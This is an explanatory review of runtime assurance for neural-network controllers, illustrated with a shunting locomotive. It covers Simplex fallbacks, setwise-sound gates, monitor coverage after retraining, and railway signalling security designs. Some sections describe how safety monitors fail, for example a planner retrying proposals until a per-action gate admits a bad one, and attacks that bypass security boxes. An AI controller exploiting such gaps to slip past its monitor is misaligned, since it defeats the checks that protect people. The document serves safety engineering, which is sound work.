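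For the locomotive, switching is probably the easiest of these methods to defend in a safety case. The fallback is a single action, and engineers can measure its stopping distance on the track. A filter or shield would give a smoother ride, but its designers would have to show that it judges every available action correctly. Like switching, either would still need a reliable measurement of the clear track.

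### Two isolated parts of one computer

The monitor must keep working when the software beside it crashes, runs late or comes under attack. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, ran a neural network and the safety functions on one computer but separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, or domains. One domain runs the network under Linux, and the researchers treat everything in it as untrustworthy. The safe domain reads the sensors that matter for safety, runs the monitor and the fallback, and controls the motors. Each domain has its own processor cores, memory and devices. The network can only propose commands, which it sends through a fixed channel, and the safe domain decides whether to use them.

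The researchers first tested this with an inverted pendulum. The fallback was a simple linear controller. Its recoverable set has no exact formula, so they estimated a region inside it. This region is an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x contains the pendulum's two angles and their speeds and P is a matrix found by optimisation. The monitor uses xᵀPx as a danger index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. It runs every 2 milliseconds, switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1, and returns control only when the index falls below 0.1. It also checks that new commands from the network keep arriving, so it can respond if Linux runs late.

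When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again. The monitor checked only the current state, not the predicted next one, so a single bad command could in principle have made the pendulum unrecoverable before the next check. The researchers accepted this risk because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set and the problem never occurred in their tests.

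The pendulum needs a command every 4 milliseconds, and the system narrowly met that deadline. In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the network, computing a command and returning it took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The monitor's own calculations took less than 0.004 milliseconds.

The second experiment resembled the locomotive more closely. A neural network steered a small rover along a 20-metre corridor course with two bends. The safe domain used only laser data, because the researchers considered distances from camera images less reliable. The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person released it. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the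 laser's 100-millisecond cycle. The isolation added almost no delay here, since more than 99 per cent of messages between the domains made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less.

The researchers then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop, because the monitor limited its speed near the walls. This is encouraging, but the attack used a channel that the researchers had built for the purpose, and nobody tried to break through the hypervisor. The researchers had also made the zones at the rover's sides small to avoid constant stops in a narrow corridor. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. The safety argument for the side walls therefore relied on the untrusted part of the system, and the attack removed that speed limit.

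A railway version would need a simpler safe domain. The rover's safe domain would be hard to verify because it ran a reduced version of Linux and a large robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Both domains share one chip, so a hardware fault could disable the network and its monitor together. Three of the seven researchers have ownership ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor, so independent tests would be valuable.

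### When stopping is unsafe or happens too often

The main objection to Simplex is that some systems cannot stop safely, and others would stop too often to be usable. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash.

If a system cannot stop, engineers can choose a fallback that keeps it moving. Hobbs and colleagues give as examples an aeroplane that flies in circles and a spacecraft that enters a safe orbit. The Boeing 777 has a complete second flight controller based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

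On the F-16 fighter, the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft went into a dive. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller here was a person, but the monitor would have worked the same way with a neural network, because it only predicts the aircraft's path.

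Needless interventions are harder to prevent. One pilot told the developers of the F-16 system that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, the developers concluded that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment a pull-up would work. Waiting this long keeps needless interventions rare but leaves little room for error in the predicted path.

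A locomotive can stop safely in most places, but a needless stop may block the track until someone deals with it. If the neural network is poor, needless stops will be frequent, however good the monitor is. Hobbs and colleagues stress that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

Degraded modes can reduce the number of stops. The rover's outer zones slowed it down before the inner zone stopped it, and the locomotive could also slow down in fog. If fog cuts the laser's range to 20 metres, the locomotive can continue at up to 5.8 m/s, because at that speed it can still stop within 20 metres. Engineers would only need to add a speed limit that depends on the laser's current range, and could keep the existing fallback.

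A multi-channel design for automated cars runs several driving systems, or channels, side by side. Each can continue the journey, though some may drive more slowly or have fewer functions. An arbiter checks their plans and selects a safe one. The car makes an emergency stop only if no channel offers a safe way to continue.

But the arbiter is more complicated than a simple switch, and the safety case now depends on it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar problem in aircraft with separate fallbacks for avoiding the ground and staying out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise at once and the system deals with the more urgent one first, it may avoid the ground by flying into the forbidden airspace. An integrated system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes much more time and money to develop.

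Much of this difficulty does not arise for the locomotive because it cannot steer, so braking is the right response to most dangers. Extra channels would mainly help it avoid needless stops, and only if they make different mistakes from one another. Two networks trained on the same photographs might well miss the same bicycle on the rails.

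## When can the model be retrained without redoing the safety case?

If the locomotive's network misses a bicycle on the rails, its engineers will want to add pictures of bicycles to the training data and retrain it. The new network may respond differently to any image, and nobody can list the differences in advance. If the safety case depended on the network, the engineers would have to rebuild the case after every retraining. Runtime assurance is meant to avoid this by basing the safety case on the monitor and the fallback, so engineers should be free to replace the network as often as they like.

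Experiments with small systems make it seem plausible that a monitored model can be retrained without redoing the safety case. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained a network that balanced an inverted pendulum, then retrained it during operation while a monitor and a fallback protected the pendulum. In the last 1,000 runs, the monitor switched to the fallback only once. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the system met the condition for handing control back to the network, which left no time to redo a safety case.

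A system with a camera and a learned planner is harder to protect than a pendulum, whose sensors measure everything the monitor needs. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, try to state exactly when the promise holds. The paper is a September 2026 preprint labelled "Draft v0.5" and has not been peer reviewed, though its main proofs are short enough to follow. It studies a gate, a monitor that checks each action the model proposes and either allows it or engages the fallback. A bad action here is one that breaks a safety limit or leaves the fallback unable to recover.

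### How retries defeat a good test

Suppose the gate tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits 5 per cent of bad ones. The risk of admitting a bad action can exceed 5 per cent, because many learned planners propose another action when the gate rejects one, or generate dozens and use the best that passes. If an obstacle blocks the track, every proposal to drive on may be bad. If the gate's errors are independent, it rejects all of k bad proposals with probability 0.95^k and admits at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^k. This is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50.

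In Wan and colleagues' example, the errors are independent because the gate judges each action by a different noisy measurement. If the test makes the same error on every proposal, retrying does not change the overall chance of an error. That chance is highest when the errors never coincide, because it is then the sum of the chances for each proposal.

| Tries | Same error every time | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide |
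|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1 |

This can happen even if the planner is not hostile. On the locomotive, the planner could repeat its proposal after each laser scan, which at ten scans a second would mean 50 proposals in five seconds. If engineers replace a planner that makes one proposal with a planner that makes 50, they may raise the risk from 5 to 92 per cent without changing the gate.

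### Certifying all the allowed actions at once

To fix this, the gate works out the whole set of allowed actions before it considers any proposal. The engineers must then show that this set is unlikely to contain any bad action, a property that Wan and colleagues call setwise soundness.

Suppose the laser measures 60 metres of clear track with an error of at most 5 metres, so the gate uses 55 metres. With the brakes from the earlier example, the allowed set is every speed up to 10 m/s, less a small margin for the time between checks. If the planner requests 12 m/s based on this scan, the gate will reject the request, however often it is repeated. As long as at least 55 metres are actually clear, every speed in the set is safe.

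The paper's first theorem concerns the worst possible model. At any one step, the probability that this model gets a bad action through equals the probability that the allowed set contains one. The proof has two halves:

- The gate executes only proposals in the set, so a bad one can get through only if the set contains it.
- A model that knew the true state of the track could pick out a bad action whenever the set contained one.

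No real model has that much information, but a guarantee that covers such a model also covers models that retry, have been retrained, or are under an attacker's control. The gate that tests actions one by one does not meet the requirement, because with 50 independent tests, the set of actions it would admit contains a bad one with probability 0.92.

The guarantee also depends on how engineers build the rest of the system. The model must have no route to the motors or brakes except through the gate. If a forgotten maintenance interface lets it send commands directly 1 per cent of the time, the gate has no effect on those commands. Engineers must also establish at design time that the fallback will work whenever the gate engages it, provided that all the earlier allowed sets were sound.

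Finally, the gate must not skip its check when the model reports high confidence, because a retrained network that always reports high confidence would never be checked. The gate may use the model's suggestions to remove actions from the safe set, since any part of a safe set is still safe. Certified control, in which the main system sends the monitor evidence for its proposal, can also meet this condition, but only if the monitor's check is sound for every certificate that any model could send.

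### Adding up the risk

For a whole journey, Wan and colleagues show that the probability of breaking a safety limit is at most

Γ + Σε + η

- Γ is the probability that, at some point in the journey, the true state lies outside the range that the gate has inferred from its sensors. For the locomotive, this means that less track is clear than the gate assumes.
- ε is the probability, at one check, that the gate admits an action that would be bad somewhere within that range. Σε adds these probabilities over all the checks in the journey.
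- η is the probability that the design-time argument fails, for example because the brakes do not perform as the engineers assumed.

Suppose none of these failures happens. Then the true state is always within the inferred range, every admitted action is safe throughout that range, and the fallback works whenever the gate engages it, so the locomotive stays within its limits. It can therefore break a limit only if at least one of the failures occurs, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their probabilities. The model does not appear in the sum, so the bound stays the same even if someone replaces the model mid-journey.

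If the gate calculates the set with a fixed, correct rule, such as the braking formula, every ε is zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. Wan and colleagues recommend this design because it leaves the state estimate as the only statistical part of the gate. Simplex is the special case in which the sensors show the state exactly, so only η remains.

Γ is hard to make small because it covers the whole journey. Suppose the laser overestimates the clear track by more than 5 metres in one scan in a million. At ten scans a second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 scans, and adding up their probabilities gives a Γ of up to 0.29. The true figure is lower if the errors come in clusters, but the engineers would need evidence of that. Γ is even harder to keep small when several quantities are estimated at once. With 13 independent quantities and a 95 per cent interval for each, all 13 intervals contain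 the true values only 51 per cent of the time.

Γ must also hold for every model that might drive the locomotive. Data from journeys under the old network describe the laser's errors only at the speeds and distances at which that network drove. If the new one takes curves faster or follows wagons more closely, the laser may err more often. A proven physical limit on the sensor's error carries over to the new network automatically, but Wan and colleagues warn that an error range calibrated on one controller's journeys does not.

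The bound is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower because a bad action does not always cause an accident. The bound applies only to a single gate on the path to the actuators, so a design with several gates on separate channels would need a new calculation.

### When two situations look the same

No gate can work well if its sensors cannot distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. Suppose a person lies flat between the rails, so low that the laser barely registers them. Driving on is safe if the track is empty and bad if the person is there. Wan and colleagues prove that any gate must satisfy

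ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the highest probability that the gate's allowed set contains a bad action when the person is present. β is the highest probability that the gate refuses to let the locomotive drive on when the track is empty. δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two situations. It is the largest difference that the person's presence makes to the probability of any set of sensor readings, so it is 0 if the readings are statistically identical in both situations and 1 if they never overlap.

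The limit holds because the gate's decision depends only on the sensor readings. Its probability of allowing "drive on" can therefore differ between the two situations by at most δ. That probability is at least 1 − β on the empty track and at most ᾱ with the person there. So 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ, which rearranges to the limit.

If δ is zero, a gate that lets the locomotive drive on 99 per cent of the time when the track is empty also does so 99 per cent of the time when the person is there. If δ is 0.3 and the operator wants the locomotive to drive on 95 per cent of the time when the track is empty, the gate will also let it drive on at least 65 per cent of the time when someone is lying there. Reducing that 65 per cent to 1 per cent, with the same target for empty tracks, would require a δ of at least 0.94. No decision rule can avoid these limits, and repeated scans help only if the person changes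 the readings at least slightly.

The locomotive can still operate safely even though the gate cannot distinguish the two situations. Engineers can fence the yard and argue in the safety case that nobody can be on the track. They can also restrict the locomotive to actions that are safe in both situations. For example, the speed limit for fog in the previous section is safe whether or not a wagon is standing beyond the laser's range. If no action is safe in both situations, the gate has to engage the fallback.

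Giving the gate the camera network's output as well could raise δ considerably, because the network may recognise the person. However, the gate would then depend on a learned model, and retraining that model would reopen the safety case. The network can therefore be retrained without redoing the safety case only where the gate can handle the dangers without it, and only if no attacker has falsified the sensor data.

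### A better driver with a less useful monitor

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the promise that engineers can retrain the model freely. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (SAFECOMP 2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether training a neural network changes how much a fixed monitor helps it. The network drove a car through a city in the CARLA driving simulator. The monitor, which had no learned parts, used laser data to track objects ahead and braked when the car came too close to them.

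The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the runs and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. They defined the monitor's coverage as the share of crashes it prevented.

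| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In traffic with twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both had it. Further training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the monitor could not prevent a larger share of those that remained. To make C5 as safe as C2 in this traffic, the monitor needed a coverage of 66 per cent, but its coverage was only 60 per cent.

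Engineers can underestimate the crash rate if they take the common shortcut of measuring the monitor's coverage once and multiplying the share it misses by each new network's crash rate. Averaged over the four traffic levels, this shortcut would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5 with the monitor, 39 per cent below the measured rate of 0.174.

Without the monitor, the simulated car crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic, even with C5. Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their figures to apply to real vehicles and claim only to have shown that the effect can occur. The experiment also favoured the monitor, which could act only when a crash was about to happen and so could never cause one. A real monitor can cause a crash, for example by braking needlessly so that another car hits the vehicle from behind. The researchers conclude that engineers must test the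 network and the monitor together after every change, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

### How both results can be true

Wan and colleagues' bound covers the worst possible model, whereas coverage is an average over the dangerous situations that one model gets into. As an invented example, suppose the locomotive's monitor prevents 90 per cent of collisions with wagons but only 20 per cent of collisions with low obstacles, because the laser often misses them.

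| | Dangerous approaches to wagons | Dangerous approaches to low obstacles | Collisions prevented | Coverage | Collisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 80 | 20 | 72 + 4 = 76 | 76% | 24 |
| New network | 10 | 35 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 36% | 29 |

The new network gets into fewer than half as many dangerous situations as the old one, yet the locomotive has more collisions. The monitor has not changed. It still misses at most 80 per cent of either kind of dangerous situation, whichever network is driving, but that guarantee is too weak to be useful. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had the same problem. It never prevented more than 76 per cent of the crashes, so it was far from providing a useful worst-case bound.

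In this example, collisions increase only because one kind of dangerous approach becomes more common. If the new network approached both wagons and low obstacles less often, the total number of collisions would have to fall. After retraining, engineers should therefore compare the network's errors for each kind of obstacle as well as overall. This comparison covers only the kinds they have thought to distinguish, so it does not fully replace a joint test.

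Engineers can retrain the network without reopening the safety case if they have good evidence that the monitor works whatever the network does. For example, they may be able to show that the laser detects every obstacle above a certain size within a certain distance. But if the safety case relies on a detection rate that they measured with the old network, they have to measure it again. They would have to do this for the signal checker by Roßbach and Leuschel, because a retrained network might make errors that look more like real signals.

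### When the vehicle changes instead

A safety case can also go out of date while the network stays the same. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a small vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. A learned controller chose the commands, and a shield corrected any that would leave too little room to brake. The shield calculated the braking distance as mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force.

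The researchers trained the controller with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5 without updating the shield. Collisions occurred, mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. When the researchers gave the shield the correct values, there were no collisions anywhere in the range. The corrected shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the controller as well made little difference to its performance in most configurations. The simulation had no noise and the shield used the simulator's own equations, so a real vehicle would need extra margins.

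A shunting locomotive's stopping distance changes whenever it couples or uncouples wagons, because its mass changes. An 80-tonne locomotive with a braking force of 80 kilonewtons slows down at 1 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop from 10 m/s, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. With 80 tonnes of wagons whose own brakes are not connected, it needs 100 metres. Engineers can leave the monitor unchanged if its approved formula takes the mass as an input, but the safety case must then show that the monitor always receives the right mass. Otherwise, they have to assume the heaviest permitted train, and a locomotive running alone will brake much earlier than necessary.

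### Checking a new version and going back to the old one

Even when the gate's guarantee covers any model, other parts of the system may depend on how the old version behaved. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose new gripping software uses 40 per cent more force and skips an alignment check. Every grip stays below the force limit, so the runtime check finds nothing wrong, but the robot's recovery procedure relied on the alignment check. The rover's small side zones in the previous section had a similar hidden dependence on the network's speed limit.

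The paper proposes four checks before a new version may take control:

- Interface: can the rest of the system still use the new version, with the same inputs and outputs?
- Policy: do the existing safety rules cover everything the new version is able to do?
- Behaviour: has it become more prone to retries, delays or near-violations, even if it succeeds more often?
- Recovery: would the fallback, and a return to the old version, still work if it failed?

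A version that passes goes through isolated tests and then a shadow phase, in which it receives the same live inputs as the old version but controls nothing. On the locomotive, the new network would process the camera images during normal shunting while the old one continued to drive, and engineers would compare their outputs. If the new version then takes over, the system keeps monitoring it and can restore the old one.

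Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. The initial checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and none of 18 good ones. They also ran six rounds of upgrades. When each new version took over immediately, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60 per cent by the last round, compared with zero under the staged process. Of the problems found before activation, 40 per cent were found in the shadow phase after the isolated tests had missed them.

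The staged process lost much of the benefit of upgrading. The robot completed 65.5 per cent of its tasks with no upgrades, 67.4 per cent with staged upgrades and 72.9 per cent with immediate ones. Results varied so much between runs that the gap between staged and immediate upgrades could be due to chance. The researchers planted the faults themselves, in the same four categories that the checks cover, so faults from real retraining may be harder to catch.

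Restoring the old network worked in only about 80 per cent of attempts, even though a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. A locomotive therefore can't rely on this as its fallback. It should brake to a stop, after which the engineers can restore the old network.

The shadow phase also tests the new version only in situations that the old version gets into, because the old version is still in control. Engineers don't see the situations that the new version would create by driving, so a change in the monitor's coverage like the one Terrosi and colleagues measured could stay hidden until the new version takes over. This matters less for the locomotive's obstacle detector, because the camera records much the same track whichever network processes the image. It would matter more for a learned planner that chooses the speed, since a faster approach changes both what the laser can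 detect in time and how much room is left to brake.

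## How does railway signalling patch security without reopening safety approval?

Engineers can choose when to release a retrained network, but they often have to install a security patch at short notice because attackers could already be using the vulnerability it fixes. Railway engineers have worked on this problem for signalling. Signalling safety logic follows written rules, so it avoids the difficulties of learned models, but the approval process is strict and the equipment now has many network connections.

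Staff in a control centre choose a route for a train. A computer called an interlocking checks that the route does not conflict with other train movements, then sends commands to object controllers beside the track, which switch the signals and move the points. If a change could affect the safety-relevant parts of this system, the national safety authority has to approve the system again. That requires a full analysis of causes and effects, which typically takes several months, according to Schlehuber, Heinrich and colleagues in *Challenges and Approaches in Securing Safety-Relevant Railway Signalling*. A security team that learns of a new exploit wants to patch the system much sooner.

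Railways used to avoid most of this conflict by running signalling on dedicated networks. They increasingly use standard computers, internet protocols and public communication lines, which are cheaper but easier to attack. Under EN 50159, the European standard for safety-related communication, engineers have to protect messages on a closed network only from bit errors, delays and lost connections. A closed network has a limited number of users and no possibility of unauthorised access. On an open network, engineers must also ensure that each message is authentic, unaltered, on time and in the right order.

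### A security shell around the safety controller

Schlehuber and colleagues propose surrounding the safety system with a "shell", a separate security system that every message must pass through. Engineers can update the shell whenever threats change, while the safety system inside stays as the authority admitted it. For an object controller, the shell is a box between the controller and the wide-area network, with these functions:

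- Encryption. The box encrypts and decrypts messages with keys that the railway issues and manages centrally. The aim is to prevent forgery, since the content of a signalling command is not secret.
- An allow-list filter. The box passes on only the commands meant for the component behind it. A box in front of a signal, for example, would discard a command to move points.
- A log. If an attacker gets through, engineers can reconstruct the steps from the log and quickly add a filter rule against them.

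The log and the filter let engineers first block messages that exploit a flaw in the safety software, and later correct the software in its regular patch cycle, with the usual approval. If an attacker floods the network instead, only the box fails. The object controller loses its connection and enters a safe state, in which a signal shows "stop", so the attack stops trains but does not cause a collision.

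*A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling* (2017), by Schlehuber, Heinrich and colleagues, describes Deutsche Bahn's plan to use this approach in its new interlockings. Each object controller gets its own security box, and a gateway beside the interlocking inspects traffic between parts of the network with different security requirements. When operators discover a new attack, they can change the rules in the gateway and the boxes as a stopgap until a patch is ready. Engineers test changes in a simulated environment before installing them. The plan excludes commercial antivirus programs from the interlocking network because their side effects are too hard to determine. The paper reports no trials against attackers, so it doesn't establish how well the defence works.

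The encryption ends at the box, so an attacker who opens the trackside cabinet can send commands directly to the safety controller over the short connection between the two. Deutsche Bahn's plan relies on alarms in the housings to detect this, and the paper recommends keeping the connection as short as possible, for example by putting both parts on one circuit board.

An attacker who breaks through the shell also faces no further security protection, so *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* (2020) proposes an additional detector that looks for single harmful commands. Such a detector could also help if the attacker has taken over a legitimate sender, such as a workstation in the control centre. The workstation's commands carry valid keys and may be on the allow-list, so encryption and a simple filter would let them through.

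### What engineers must show after each update

Engineers can update the shell without a new safety approval only if the safety case already states what the safety system needs from it. Schlehuber and colleagues call these requirements key performance indicators, and they correspond to the interface contract of the two-layer proposal. The authority approves the safety system together with the indicators. After each security update, engineers have to show that the interface has not changed for the worse and that the shell still meets the indicators, but they do not have to repeat the rest of the safety analysis.

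The paper gives availability as an example, and delay is another candidate. Suppose the locomotive's laser data pass through a security component on the way to the monitor. The earlier stopping distance of 55 metres at 10 m/s included a delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes take hold. The safety case might reserve 0.1 seconds of this for the security component. If an update raises the component's delay from 0.05 to 0.08 seconds, the 55-metre stopping distance remains valid. If the update raises it to 0.15 seconds, the locomotive travels up to half a metre further than the safety case allows. Even for this small distance, engineers would have to reject the update or recalculate the stopping distance and seek approval.

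The railway also has to give safety messages priority on the network. Otherwise, a security component that meets its delay limit in the laboratory could exceed it during a large log transfer over the same connection.

Engineers would need to test each type of permitted message separately, including rare ones, because the shell can meet an average delivery target while blocking one type entirely. Suppose the contract requires the shell to deliver 99.9 per cent of valid messages, and one valid message in 10,000 is an emergency stop. If a faulty filter rule discards every emergency stop, the shell still delivers 99.99 per cent of valid messages, so the update passes.

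Signalling has some protection against this mistake because its safety protocols do not rely on the network to deliver messages correctly. EN 50159 lists sequence numbers and timeouts among the standard defences. If the filter discards a numbered message, the receiver can detect the gap and enter a safe state. A faulty update then delays trains instead of causing an accident. The locomotive would need the same defences inside its safety layer, where a security update cannot change them.

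### Checking that the security component still works

Adding even one component creates work for safety engineers. *Safety vs. Security* (Braband and Schäbe, 2021) points out that a component with no safety function can still slow the system down or make it less reliable. If it connects to an outside network, it may also give intruders a new way in. Braband, of the signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the architecture matters more than the management process in reconciling safety with security.

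If a security filter fails by letting everything through, normal traffic continues and nothing looks wrong. The safety system, or a person following a set procedure, therefore has to check the filter regularly, for example by sending a harmless message that it should block and confirming that the message does not arrive.

Encryption between two stations is easier to monitor. If the device at one end stops encrypting correctly, the device at the other end cannot decrypt its messages, and the receiving station immediately detects that messages are missing. Braband and Schäbe consider further monitoring unnecessary because both devices are very unlikely to develop the same fault within a few milliseconds. This reasoning applies only to random faults. A maintenance team could switch off encryption at both ends, leave the default keys in place or keep using an outdated algorithm, and messages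 would still arrive. The railway therefore has to prevent errors that affect both ends through its procedures.

### Two channels that must agree

Some security software, such as a virus checker, has to run on the same computer as the safety application. To avoid changing the approved computer every time the security software is updated, Braband and Schäbe divide the system into two channels. Both run the same safety application, which doesn't change with security updates.

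The sealed channel runs only the safety application, and engineers protect it against physical and electronic tampering. The patchable channel runs the same application, along with the virus checker and any other software that needs frequent updates. A separate component, the voter, carries out a safety-critical action such as moving a set of points only if both channels request it. The voter can also check that the safety application is unchanged in both channels, for example by comparing a hash, a short value calculated from the program code.

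Suppose an attacker takes over the patchable channel, perhaps through a flawed update to the virus checker:

| Sealed channel | Patchable channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the action | Requests the action | The voter carries it out |
| Requests the action | Attacker withholds the request | Nothing happens |
| Does not request the action | Attacker requests it | Nothing happens |

The attacker can block an action but cannot cause one alone. Whether blocking is safe depends on the action. The locomotive's voter should require both channels to agree before it releases the brakes or allows movement, but either channel should be able to apply the brakes by itself. If braking also required agreement, the attacker could prevent an emergency stop.

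A successful attack also removes the protection that two channels normally provide against hardware faults. If the attacker makes the patchable channel always request movement, a single fault in the sealed channel could move the locomotive when it should stand still. Operators therefore need to detect the attack and repair the patchable channel soon.

The agreement rule also reduces availability. If each channel works 99.9 per cent of the time and failures are independent, both work at once 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8 per cent of the time. Expected downtime roughly doubles, from 8.8 to 17.5 hours a year. Patching can account for much of this downtime. If engineers patch the patchable channel every week and each restart takes ten minutes, that channel is unavailable for 8.7 hours a year even without failures. These restarts matter less on the locomotive if engineers install patches while it is out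 of service.

Braband and Schäbe suggest that larger systems could use two sealed and two patchable channels and act only when at least three of the four agree. With the same figures, three or more channels would be available 99.9994 per cent of the time, because the system can tolerate any single failure. An attacker who controls both patchable channels still needs the agreement of a sealed one. The calculation assumes that channels fail independently, but the same faulty patch could disable both patchable channels at once. Engineers should therefore patch one and check that it works before patching the other.

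The paper leaves out the inputs, power supply, communication and separation of the channels. These could matter more than the failures in the calculation. For example, if both channels receive the same false sensor reading, they will agree on the wrong action.

### Keeping some security inside the frozen part

Safety and security cannot always be fully separated, because some safety systems already contain security functions. The European Train Control System, for example, protects its messages cryptographically as part of safe transmission. In the mixed design that Braband and Schäbe describe, these functions stay in the frozen part, and a patchable security component outside it provides the main defence against attackers.

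Security functions inside the safety-approved code have to remain adequate until the next safety update, so engineers should choose algorithms that are stronger than currently necessary. They should keep firewalls and network drivers outside the approved code, since these often need patches. If an algorithm inside becomes weak, engineers can add a stronger one outside without changing the approved code. At the next safety update, they can replace the weak algorithm and remove the temporary one.

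The mixed design can make filtering harder. If the frozen part encrypts the whole content of a message, a filter outside it cannot read the command and can check only information such as the sender and the message length. Where secrecy is unnecessary, engineers can authenticate messages without encrypting them. The filter can then read each command, and the frozen part can still detect any alteration made in transit.

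### Safety and security on the same hardware

The HASELNUSS project tried to remove the exposed connection between the security box and the safety controller by running both on one computer. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Safety and Security Applications* (Birkholz, Krauß and colleagues, 2018) describes the design, in which uncertified security functions run beside a certified safety application. The aim is to add these functions without voiding the safety application's certificate.

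A small operating system called a separation kernel isolates the two, much as the hypervisor did on the rover, and reserves enough processor time for the safety application to meet its deadlines. The kernel can be certified to SIL 4, the highest of the four railway safety integrity levels.

Shared hardware allows more extensive security functions than a simple filter:

- At start-up, the computer checks that its software is unaltered. A security chip then helps it to prove this to a central management system.
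- A health monitor looks for changes in the programs while they run, since a check at start-up cannot detect a later attack.
- An intrusion detector compares network traffic with what the signalling system should be sending. Detectors in the same area can share information to recognise harmful commands.

A program can sometimes learn another program's secrets by measuring how the two share the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The kernel can clear the cache whenever it switches away from a program with confidential data. The design also fixes in advance which programs share the computer, so an attacker can't simply add another.

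HASELNUSS limits security responses to disturbances that the safety application already tolerates. The application has to cope with some delay, some lost messages and even a broken connection, because these also happen without an attack. If the intrusion detector blocks a suspicious message, the application handles it as an ordinary lost message, which its safety case already covers. Engineers can base the limits in an interface contract on these tolerances.

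But when the paper appeared, the team had not finished specifying or implementing the design. They believed they could keep the safety case and planned to discuss certification with the German Federal Railway Office. They still had to measure how the kernel and the security functions affected timing. The paper therefore shows a plausible proposal, not an approved railway system. The kernel could also be a common cause of failure, because a flaw in it could expose both the safety and the security software.

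### The case for engineering safety and security together

The main objection to separation is that attacks can create safety hazards, and engineers who analyse safety and security separately may miss some of these hazards. The United Kingdom's National Protective Security Authority makes this case in its *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*. The code treats a safety case as incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security, and recommends including security specialists in hazard analysis.

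One example in the code is an electronic door lock that stays locked when it fails, which keeps intruders out but could trap people in a fire. If the two teams worked alone, the security team might choose this lock and the safety team might choose one that always opens. Only a joint analysis can find a solution acceptable to both, such as a lock with a protected emergency release on the inside.

A redundant second computer protects against hardware faults, but it also gives attackers another target. If the two computers share a vulnerability, one attack can disable both, so a safety analysis that counts them as independent will underestimate the risk. The analysis will also underestimate the risk if it treats a security component as independent when that component's failures make the safety system less reliable.

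Supporters of separation can accept all of this, because engineers can still analyse the components together when the components and their update schedules are separate. The shell requires joint work at the start, because safety engineers have to decide how much delay they can tolerate and security engineers have to decide what they can deliver. The code also supports part of the separation argument. It recommends that security protection should ideally be independent enough for engineers to update it quickly without changing the safety function, and that the safety case should explain how they will do so.

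The shell proposal and the code still differ on how closely engineers must examine each patch. Under the shell proposal, they check the interface and the agreed indicators. The code recommends assessing how every update affects the safety and security of the whole railway, and installing it only if that effect is tolerable or if leaving the system unpatched would be intolerable. If engineers delay an update, the code recommends that someone with the authority approve the decision and the reasons for it.

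The broader assessment is safer if the indicators are incomplete, as in the example of the discarded emergency stops. But if it took months for every patch, the railway would be exposed to known attacks in the meantime, which is also a safety risk. A sensible compromise is to do the joint analysis thoroughly when writing the contract, then check routine patches against it. Safety engineers should examine a patch before installation if it changes something the contract does not cover.

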